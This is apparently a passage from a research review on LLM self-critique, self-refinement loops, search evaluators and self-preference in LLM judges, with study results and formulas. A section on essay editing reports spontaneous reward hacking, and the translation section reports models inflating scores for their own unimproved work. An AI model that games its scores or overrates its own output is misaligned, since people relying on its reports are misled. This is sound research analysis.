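Self-critique made results worse on every task except Blocksworld. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the main cause was false rejection. GPT-4 accepted only 5 of 118 correct colourings and 3 of 103 correct plans, so it discarded good answers for worse ones. Rejecting nearly everything is a different fault from overlooking one's own errors. In the Game of 24, some false rejections did not come from bad arithmetic. Given expressions that equal 24, GPT-4 calculated the right value for 81.6% but accepted only 79.1%.

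The exact checker's advantage came mainly from judging answers correctly. When Stechly and colleagues repeated the original prompt up to 15 times without feedback and let the checker pick a correct answer, GPT-4 solved 28% of the Game of 24 puzzles, 40% of the colouring problems, 68% of the Blocksworld problems and 9% of the Mystery problems.

The error rates in the last two columns may not apply to GPT-4's own answers. GPT-4 solved only 4% of Mystery Blocksworld problems at the first attempt, yet a fifth of the plans in the verdict test were correct, so they can't all have been its ordinary attempts. The Game of 24 results are weak evidence that the error rates differ. Suppose GPT-4 could solve 30 of the 100 games, each with a one-in-six chance per attempt, and none of the other 70. That would match both the 5% for first answers and the 28% for 15 attempts. With the error rates in the table,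 resampling until GPT-4 accepted an answer should then solve about 18 games, but the self-critique loop solved 3. GPT-4 may have judged its own answers less accurately than those in the test. Its mistaken criticisms may also have made later attempts worse, or these harder games may have been harder to check. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results in Blocksworld with models from 2024. Self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3% on problems with three to five blocks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. The critique prompt listed the conditions each action requires, and the model had to go through the plan one action at a time, check those conditions and write down the resulting arrangement of blocks. These steps can expose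 errors in the plan, and a model asked only for a verdict may not carry them out.

Taking a majority vote among five critiques brought Gemini close to its results with an exact checker. A vote would not correct fixed misconceptions, so few of Gemini's errors in this task can have been of that kind. On a harder task, planning deliveries between cities, Gemini improved only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and the smaller Gemma 2 27B gained nothing in Blocksworld. The method also needs explicit rules to check against, which many reasoning problems lack.

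### Searching over thoughts since 2025

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent sampling as the number of solutions grew. They trained the search's evaluators starting from the weights of the generator, either Mistral 7B or DeepSeekMath 7B, and counted a problem as solved if any solution was correct. Beam search solved more problems with a single solution, in some cases by more than 20 points, but fewer with 32 solutions, by nearly 30 points for one type of evaluator on MATH-500.

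In 77–89% of the failed searches analysed, the generator had produced steps that could still lead to the right answer, but the evaluator discarded all of them at some level. Search also fell further behind sampling as problems got harder. For DeepSeekMath with one type of evaluator, search with 32 solutions trailed sampling by 3 points on the easiest of these problems and 24 points on the hardest. This is consistent with the evaluator failing most often where the generator does, although easy problems also leave less room for a gap. The measure also favours independent sampling, because it leaves out the task of picking the correct solution and because paths in a beam often share their early steps.

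Differences in wording can disrupt these searches too. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) reports that trained evaluators may give different scores to steps that differ only in phrasing or style. The search then keeps switching between paths and leaves many unfinished. It may also explore several versions of the same idea as if they were separate ideas.

If the candidates are too similar, the evaluator has little to choose from. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight responses to each creative writing prompt, using ordinary Tree of Thoughts branching. On average, only two to three of the eight were distinct, depending on how much randomness the sampling allowed. Telling the model to take a different approach in each branch raised this to four to five. These tasks had no correct answer, so the study doesn't show how often such clustering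 hides a solution.

Some newer methods add more model judgements. To save computation, Hamm and Ajanovic also ask the model whether each new state is novel and prune those it judges repetitive, so a state can be wrongly rejected at this step too.

Pendurkar and Sharon (2025), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, removed the evaluation prompt. Their program divides each state's depth by the probability that the generator assigned to the thoughts leading to it, then extends the state with the lowest result. In tests with four small models, this did at least as well as depth-first search in every setting. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic puzzles, from 49.0% to 70.4% accuracy, although the depth-first search used both the generator's probabilities and a self-evaluation prompt.

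The result suggests that a small model's explicit verdicts may add little to what its probabilities already provide, but it does not show that self-evaluation was useless, because the order of the search also changed. The probabilities do not protect against a shared blind spot, however. In the game with 3 3 8 8, a model that rarely proposes 8/3 gives it a low probability, so the search would rank it low even if it came up.

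## Feedback and stopping in self-refinement loops

A self-refinement loop works on one draft at a time, so the model's feedback determines both when the loop stops and how the draft changes. If the model approves a wrong answer, the loop returns it. If the model keeps asking for changes that suit its own taste, the loop can run for many rounds without improving anything. In *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2023) warned of two stopping errors: halting on a bad draft and revising an acceptable one.

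Where answers are right or wrong, three numbers determine what a loop is worth. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $r$ the share of wrong answers the loop repairs, and $b$ the share of correct answers it breaks. Accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,b.$$

A model that starts at 90% accuracy has nine correct answers for every wrong one. Refinement therefore raises accuracy only if $r$, the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, is more than nine times $b$, the fraction of correct answers it makes wrong. Accepting wrong answers keeps $r$ low, and rejecting correct ones raises $b$.

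### Self-Refine by task

Self-Refine's average gain was 20 points, but the gains varied widely between tasks. These are the 2023 results for ChatGPT and GPT-4, before and after the loop.

| Task | ChatGPT before | ChatGPT after | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue replies** | 40.1 | 59.9 | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| **Reversing a text's sentiment** | 11.4 | 43.2 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| **Writing with 20–30 required words** | 44.0 | 67.0 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
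| **Code readability** | 27.7 | 63.1 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| **Inventing acronyms** | 27.2 | 37.2 | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| **Speeding up code** | 23.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| **Mathematics** | 74.8 | 75.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The rows use different measures. The dialogue figures add up to 100 because they are shares of head-to-head comparisons, so GPT-4's 49-point gain means judges preferred the revised reply about three times in four.

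The content of the feedback mattered more for some tasks than for others. In sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and zero with none. In acronym writing, GPT-3.5 scored 56.4%, 54.0% and 48.0% under the same three conditions, against 41.6% for its first drafts. Trying again without feedback therefore accounted for nearly half of the gain seen with specific feedback.

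In mathematics, the loop usually stopped at once. Madaan and colleagues report that ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about 25% of its first answers were wrong. Even if every answer it did not approve was wrong, it approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, it could repair some of the mistakes it had not noticed, and the gain from refinement rose to more than 5 points.

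### Stopping with the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the large gains that some earlier studies had reported on reasoning tasks to the stopping rule. The earlier programs compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without this check. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for at most two rounds. They tested it on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

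| Model and test | First answer | Loop stops when correct | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, GSM8K** | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| **GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA** | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| **GPT-3.5, HotpotQA** | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| **GPT-4, GSM8K** | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| **GPT-4, CommonSenseQA** | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| **GPT-4, HotpotQA** | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

If an answer key decides when to stop, $b$ is zero because the loop never changes a correct answer. Accuracy can then only rise, even if the feedback is worthless. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so using the key to find wrong answers and replacing them with random untried options would fix half of them in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5 to about 88% and GPT-4 to 91%. With their own feedback, GPT-3.5 did barely better than this and GPT-4 did worse.

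Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 broke more correct answers than it repaired wrong ones. Its accuracy on CommonSenseQA collapsed because it rejected correct answers, whereas Self-Refine stopped in mathematics because the model approved answers too easily. Both experiments used versions of GPT-3.5, so its leniency evidently depended a great deal on the task and the prompt. Llama 2 70B initially scored 62.0% on GSM8K. After one round of refinement, it scored 58.0% if the prompt asked it to verify its answer and 43.5% if the prompt asked it to report any serious problems.

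Huang and colleagues also explained much of Self-Refine's success at writing text that includes a set of required words. The original drafting prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include every word, but the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When they added that instruction to the drafting prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the required words without the loop, and adding the loop reduced this to 75.1%.

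Their last objection concerns the number of model calls. A loop uses several, so a fair comparison gives the alternative the same number. On GSM8K, taking the most common of nine independent answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%. A debate among copies of the model, also with nine responses, reached 83.0%.

### Choosing among its own drafts

If a model cannot tell its better drafts from its worse ones, more rounds of revision are unlikely to help reliably. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-[In]Correct*, tested this ability by having each model write several answers to a question and then choose the best. They compared the chosen answer's score with that of an answer drawn at random from the same set. The tasks covered mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions and following instructions.

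In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random draw. GPT-4 Turbo improved from 93.6% to 94.3% on GSM8K, while Llama 2 13B Chat fell from 28.3% to 22.8%. For strong models, these results are weaker evidence than they look, because choosing helps only on questions where some candidates are right and others wrong, and there are few such questions when a model is right 94% of the time.

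In a more informative follow-up, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with much cruder ones, such as the correct answer to a different trivia question or a number 100 times too large. The models then chose better, by a wide margin on trivia. They could evidently choose between candidates, but had trouble when the wrong ones were plausible answers they had written themselves. The experiment did not test whether another model's plausible errors would have been just as difficult.

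Jiang and colleagues also reran five of the Self-Refine tasks to see why refinement appeared to work there. In the task of writing with required words, revisions mostly extended the previous text and often ignored the feedback, yet the score kept rising. In sentiment reversal, the text became more and more positive, and in the readability task, variable names became longer. A revision can raise a score by moving further in one easy direction. When the models compared successive versions, they chose the later one between 46.5% and 58.7% of the time, depending on the task, which gives little support to the idea that the loop was steadily improving the text.

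### When the model's scores rise and quality does not

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the gap between a model's scores and actual quality over ten rounds. The main task was translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. The model marked errors in its own translation, which lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of -25. The model then revised the translation, and the program kept the revision only if the model gave it a higher score.

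If $\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]$ is the score expected from the model for translation $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its true quality, the bias over $n$ translations is

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\bigr).$$

A positive value means that the model overrates its work. An average of zero could still hide many small overestimates balanced by a few large underestimates. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how lopsided the individual errors are around zero. Over all pairs of errors, let $D$ be the average size of the difference between the two, and $S$ the average size of their sum. Then

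$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{D}{S}.$$

This distance skewness is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero, as with equal numbers of +5 and -5. It is 1 if every error is +5.

Most of the study used an automatic measure as a proxy for true quality. In a smaller check, a graduate student scored Yoruba translations by hand, with these results.

| Model | Bias at first | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness at first | Skewness after ten rounds |
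|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| **Gemini** | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed the disease, and both the human and GPT-4 scored this -11. Two revisions later, the translation still had the same errors. The human again scored it -11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0. Across the test set, the loop made the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure, but not more accurate.

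The outcome changed when an outside evaluator compared each draft with a reference translation and gave GPT-4 the location, type and severity of each error, but no corrections. GPT-4 then raised the score of the sentence about the mice from -11 to -1 in two revisions. As in mathematics, the model could correct errors once something else had found them.

Some of the growth in bias can occur even if the model doesn't score its own style higher. Keeping only higher-scoring revisions selects for overrated drafts, as does picking the top score from a large pool. When Llama 2 7B picked the translation it scored highest from 32 samples, its bias was 20.9, compared with 8.75 for a single sample.

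High bias may also reflect general leniency, and a further experiment by Xu and colleagues helps to assess this. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated another system's translations, but after each model paraphrased them, its scores became more generous relative to their quality. Paraphrasing had mostly made the translations worse, and the models mistook the changes for improvements. This suggests that the models had some difficulty noticing damage they had done themselves, although the test covered only 100 sentences.

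### Essays and shared context

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared model and human scores in essay editing. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. One model acted as both author and judge, starting from 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge gave comments and scores from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote the essay. Human raters used the same scoring guide, and none saw more than one version of the same essay.

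With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and the human scores improved in its later rounds.

Pan and colleagues then gave the essays to a second GPT-3.5 judge that had not seen the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores stayed close to the human scores. Since both judges had the same weights, the conversation history must have contributed to the first judge's inflated scores.

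The experiment also varied how much of the history each role saw. Model and human scores drifted apart when author and judge both saw one earlier round, and further apart when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The gap apparently depended on both roles seeing the same history, since a long history alone was not enough to cause it. But with 23 essays in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap. The same model filled both roles, so the experiment cannot show whether a different model would have become just as generous after reading the same conversation.

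### Finding the faulty step

The evidence so far suggests that models can repair errors they fail to notice. More recent work indicates that they can also find where their reasoning went wrong if it is divided into separate steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write one complete step at a time and numbered the steps. If the final answer failed a check, the model named the first faulty step. The program deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

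The tests covered eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and six sets of mathematics, science and commonsense questions. When an answer key was used to identify the model's wrong answers, the method achieved gains of 20–40% over ordinary chain of thought. Part of this came from writing in separate steps, which often improved first answers too, and part came from the answer key, which kept the model from changing correct answers. In a fairer comparison, the stepwise method gained more than a loop that had the same key but worked on continuous text, where the model had to quote the faulty passage.

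It also located errors better. In 60–80% of cases, the steps before the blamed one contained no error, compared with 30–45% for continuous text. Restarting from an error-free beginning led to a correct answer two to four times as often as restarting from a faulty one. Always blaming an early step would also produce error-free beginnings, but the larger models usually chose steps close to the actual error, as judged by three stronger models. Those three all named the same step in only 51% of cases.

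These results count against the strong version of the blind-spot argument, that a model cannot detect its own errors at all. Without the answer key, however, the model must also decide whether there is an error, and this remained the weak point. The model's own check flagged 68.3% of wrong answers but also 33.1% of correct ones. The loop changed 10.9% of the initially correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. By the formula above, a loop with these rates would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 36%.

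Stricter checking did not help much. When the loop continued only if all nine checks marked the answer wrong, it broke 6.0% of correct answers and repaired 3.5% of wrong ones. Both rates fell by nearly the same factor, so the break-even accuracy stayed at about 37%.

Samanta and colleagues got better results with a different stopping rule. They noticed that the loop did most of its damage when it ran out of rounds, or when the check reported an error but the model could not find a faulty step. In those cases, they returned the first answer instead of the latest one. The loop then corrected more answers than it made wrong, and it outperformed Self-Refine with every model except the smallest.

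In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) reports that all three models tested were worse at correcting their errors when told where the errors were, which seems to contradict the finding about location. The results may differ because Samanta and colleagues removed the faulty text, whereas a hint can leave it in place. Li also found that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and the more accurate DeepSeek only 16.7%, and proposed that stronger models make deeper mistakes. But DeepSeek answered 94% of the 500 problems correctly, so its correction rate is based on about five corrections out of about 30 errors, which is too few to support that conclusion.

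### What still holds for reasoning models

The claim that self-correction lowers accuracy on reasoning tasks no longer holds in general. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models without answer keys or tools. One task, SAT, was to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can be hard, but anyone can check one by substituting the values.

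On this task, self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a reasoning model, from 97% to 100%. No model changed correct answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. Gemini also improved slightly on a broad set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 80.9% to 82.3% on questions without answer options. Stav and colleagues didn't compare the loop with independent attempts using the same amount of computation, so the extra computation may explain part of the gains.

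Accuracy can also improve for reasons other than checking. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% even though it abandoned 63% of its correct answers, mainly because it had so few correct answers to lose. If every question had five options, switching each answer to a random alternative would have raised accuracy to 21.6%.

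The format of an answer can create a false impression of self-correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in content from cases where the scoring program could not read one of the answers. Format accounted for almost all of the apparent gains and losses in small and medium-sized models, and the change due to content was close to zero in the capable models among them.

Self-refinement results obtained with answer keys still overstate what a model can do without them. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, ran Self-Refine on Qwen3-8B with and without access to the correct answers. On competition mathematics, the model scored 80.2% before refinement, 84.4% after refinement with the answers and 73.0% after refinement without them. Its average across ten tasks rose from 60.9 to 72.8 with the answers and to 65.0 without them, so unaided refinement helped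 on some tasks and hurt on others.

Reasoning models also stop revising while their work is still unsatisfactory. In *RefineBench* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues gave 34 models 1,000 problems from mathematics, law, the humanities and other fields. A response passed only if it met every item on a checklist averaging about ten items. The models could revise for up to five turns and decide when to stop.

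| Model | First response | After self-refinement | After feedback on missed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| **GPT-5** | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

Most models stopped after three or four turns, when the large majority of responses were still failing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it received the full checklist without being told which items it had missed. Lee and colleagues concluded that models can often correct problems but struggle to identify them. The comparison probably exaggerates that difference, because many checklists came from reference answers and could reveal part of the solution.

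DeepSeek-R1 had learned to check itself while solving a problem. It did so often in its first trace, but much less when asked to refine its answer on later turns. Its reasoning became 69.7% shorter, and in one example it mostly confirmed that the earlier solution was consistent instead of looking for another approach.

Training can change this behaviour when prompting does not. When Han and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to revise its reasoning as it went, its average score over the ten tasks fell from 55.9 to 40.2. After reinforcement learning that rewarded useful revisions and penalised harmful or needless ones, the average was 61.7.

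The evidence of steadily rising self-scores is harder to apply to reasoning models. Xu et al. and Pan et al. used models from 2023 and early 2024, and both found less inflation in stronger models. Their results show that a self-refinement loop can drift away from human judgement, but the amount of drift they measured is a poor guide to the amount in newer models.

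## Self-preference: authorship, familiar text or hard questions

A model that overrates its own drafts may be showing self-preference, meaning it rates or chooses its own output above another's by more than quality justifies. Experimenters usually test for this by giving a model two answers to the same question, one its own, and asking which is better. A model might pick its own answer too often for at least three reasons, which lead to different predictions.

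The model may recognise its own writing and favour it for that reason. If so, models better at recognising their own text should favour it more, and labelling the text as someone else's should weaken the preference.

Alternatively, the model may favour any text that it finds probable. Researchers measure how improbable a text is to a model by its perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

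A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity because the model sampled it from its own token probabilities. A preference for familiar, low-perplexity text should therefore extend to similar text from other sources, such as closely related models.

Or the model may often vote for its own wrong answers only because it judges badly on questions it cannot answer. Its own answers to those questions are usually wrong. In that case it should vote for other models' wrong answers to the same questions just as often.

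The cause of self-preference matters for self-evaluation, where one model usually writes every candidate. If the model favours text because it wrote it, all the scores would rise together, so more wrong answers would reach a fixed pass mark but the ranking would stay the same. If it favours text to which it assigns high probability, the ranking would shift towards drafts that follow the model's habits, including its habitual mistakes. If hard questions are the cause, the model's verdicts are least reliable on the problems where its drafts are most often wrong, and hiding who wrote the drafts would not help.

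### Recognising its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested the recognition explanation with news summaries. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human-written summaries. They gave each model pairs of unlabelled summaries, one of them its own, and asked it to pick either the better summary or the one it had written. Models often choose differently when the two options are swapped, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

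All three models recognised their own summaries more often than chance, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. The models also favoured their own summaries. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, a GPT-3.5 judge with the same standards should give its own summary 40%. Instead, the two judges' scores for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. This shows that each judge leaned towards its own work, but two judges with different standards would produce the same pattern if each wrote summaries to meet its own standards.

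Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to change how well the models recognised their own summaries. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and a version's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or counting their vowels, fell along the same line.

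Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. Both scores are average probabilities, so a model that already leans towards its own summaries will score higher on both questions if it becomes more confident, even if none of its choices change. The training did make the models more confident. Training a model to pick its own summary from a pair may also teach it to pick that summary whatever the question.

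Other results from the same study are mixed. When shown one summary at a time, GPT-4 nearly always denied having written it, even when the summary was its own, yet it still tended to rate its own summaries higher. Swapping the authorship labels on XSUM summaries led GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to favour the summary wrongly credited to them, but the swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2.

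### Deserved and harmful preference

Summaries have no answer key, so a model that prefers its own summaries may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with known answers: MATH-500, 1,000 questions from the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, and the short programming problems of MBPP+. Eleven judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. A judge could choose either answer or declare a tie.

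To separate deserved from harmful self-preference, Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. The table shows four of the judges on MATH-500. The second column covers all pairs. The third is the share of a judge's votes for its own answer that were correct, and the last is how often it chose its own answer when only the other answer was correct.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Correct when it chose itself | Chose itself when wrong |
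|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 7.9% | 51.8% | 32.7% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 35.5% | 93.5% | 56.9% |
| **Qwen2.5 72B** | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |

Qwen2.5 72B kept voting for its own answer even when that answer was wrong, but its votes for itself were nearly always correct because it was rarely wrong. Judges that solved more problems also judged more accurately, but on MATH-500 and MMLU, when they were wrong, they tended to stick to their own answers more often than weaker judges did. The Llama models are an exception on MATH-500, where the 70B model did this barely more often than the 3B model.

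The 86.2% figure is an unweighted average over seven rivals. Qwen always chose its own wrong answer against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The weaker rivals seldom solved a problem that Qwen got wrong, so the 100% rates against them probably come from very few cases.

The choice of rival also made a large difference on MMLU. When Qwen2.5 72B was wrong, it chose its own answer over GPT-4o's correct one 20.7% of the time and over Llama 3.2 1B's correct one every time. A fixed preference for answers it wrote would not explain this gap. Either Qwen was responding to how convincing the rival's text was, or the two rivals were right on different kinds of questions.

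### Someone else's wrong answer

Chen and colleagues showed that judges vote for their own wrong answers, but not that authorship was the reason. A judge that chose at random would vote for its own wrong answers half the time, even with no preference for itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, made the comparison needed to test whether authorship matters.

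They start by splitting a judge's overall bias in two. Let $A$ be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is the better one. Let $L$ be its average probability of voting for itself in those pairs, and $I$ the same probability in the pairs where its answer is worse. The judge votes for itself at a rate of $AL + (1-A)I$, whereas a perfect judge would do so at a rate of $A$. The difference is

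$$\text{Bias} = \underbrace{(1-A)\,I}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{A\,(1-L)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}.$$

Suppose a judge's answer is better in 70% of pairs and worse in the other 30%, and the judge votes for 90% of its better answers and 50% of its worse ones. Its votes for worse answers give it 15 points of unearned credit, and its votes against better answers leave 7 points of merit unrecognised, so its bias is 8 points. If it voted for only 79% of its better answers, the two terms would cancel almost exactly and it would look unbiased, although it still voted for half of its worse answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on $I$.

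Their control uses the same question and the same correct rival, but replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If $v(a)$ is the probability that the judge prefers answer $a$ to the rival's answer, then the excess for that question is

$$\text{excess} = v(a_{\text{judge}}) - v(a_{\text{substitute}}),$$

where $a_{\text{judge}}$ and $a_{\text{substitute}}$ are the wrong answers of the judge and the substitute model. If several other models also got the question wrong, the control averages over them. A judge that is merely confused by the question should have an average excess of about zero.

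Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 16 models and 9 datasets while repeating four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery et al. and Chen et al. For tasks without an answer key, other language models decided which response was better. The table shows some of the results, with the first and last columns of figures taken from the paper and the middle one calculated by subtraction.

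| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU** | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| **Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU** | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU** | 18.7% | 31.3% | -12.6 |
| **Qwen2.5 72B, MATH-500** | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, MATH-500** | 21.4% | 25.2% | -3.8 |
| **Gemma 2 9B, general instructions** | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
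| **GPT-4, XSUM summaries** | 47.2% | 70.0% | -22.8 |

In most rows, the judge often voted for other models' bad answers, which supports the hard-question explanation. But some judges clearly favoured their own bad answers over other models'. On MMLU, this excess rose steadily with size for the Qwen models, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Of the 54 results in the full table, 28 remained statistically significant after the control.

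The control also helps to explain why the rival mattered so much to Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU. Against correct answers from GPT-4o, Qwen gave its own wrong answers 30.9% of the vote and other models' wrong answers about 19%. Against correct answers from Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 99.6% and about 87%. Changing the rival moved the vote by nearly 70 points even when Qwen had written neither answer, while the excess for its own answers stayed at about 12 points. (Against the other five rivals it ranged from 9.5 to 33.6.)

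For GPT-4's summaries, the control reversed the self-preference rather than just removing it. The substitutes for GPT-4 were the newer models Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B. GPT-5, the referee, had judged that their summaries lost to the same rival as GPT-4's, but they could still have been better than GPT-4's, so GPT-4 may have been right to prefer them.

The same difficulty affects the whole method, because one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their substitutes had similar success rates overall. They also tried two stricter comparisons on the three tasks with answer keys, one of which used only substitutes that had given the same wrong final answer as the judge. Llama 3.3 70B then had an excess of 13.5 points and Qwen2.5 72B one of 7.9. A shared false belief about the answer cannot explain these figures, since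 both candidates reached the same conclusion. The judge must have preferred something in the wording or reasoning of its own answer, either because it was more persuasive or because the judge had written it.

The other comparison used only the two substitutes closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B again had an excess of 7.9 points, with a standard error of 3.8, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell to 2.1, with a standard error of 3.2. The evidence for a preference specific to the judge's own text is therefore reasonable for Qwen2.5 72B and weaker for Llama 3.3 70B.

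### What the 89.6% measures

The paper describes its 89.6% figure in two ways. The abstract implies that the results that stay significant make up 89.6% of all measured self-preference. In the introduction, 89.6% is the average share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for, and the conclusion accordingly puts the remainder at 10.4%.

The results support the introduction. For each judge and dataset, Roytburg and colleagues list the percentage by which the control reduced the judge's votes for its own worse answers. The unweighted average reduction is 89.6% across the 50 results outside news summarisation, and 93.5% with the four summarisation results included.

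The control reduces measured self-preference by 89.6% on average, but the reduction varies by model. It exceeds 100% when a judge favours other models' bad answers over its own, as Llama 3.2 3B does on MMLU (167%). Capping every reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. The reduction is smaller for some of the stronger judges, at 63% for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH-500 and 64% for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU. For Qwen2.5 32B on general instructions it is 47%, so more than half of the measured preference remains.

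The 89.6% figure also doesn't show that self-evaluation is mostly safe, because a generator and judge that both fail on the same hard questions make correlated errors whether or not authorship affects the judgment. In that case, disguising the author would help little, but using a judge that can answer the question might help a lot. The control replaced the author and kept the judge, so it can't show how well a different judge would have done on the same questions.

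It also leaves open how much familiarity contributes. If a judge also finds another model's text familiar, subtracting the votes for that text removes part of the effect of familiarity along with that of difficulty. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this within families by leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family, which made little difference, but models from different companies can also write alike.

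### Reasoning before the verdict

In the experiments so far, the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Chen and colleagues also let five of the judges reason before answering, and then tested long reasoning in versions that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Both kinds of reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 29.5% of the time with no reasoning and 22.8% of the time with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The version trained to imitate R1 did so 15.3% of the time.

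The last figure comes from a model with different weights, so the extra reasoning may not be the only cause. The measure also covers only problems that the judge itself got wrong, so the R1-trained version was tested on a different set of problems from the original.

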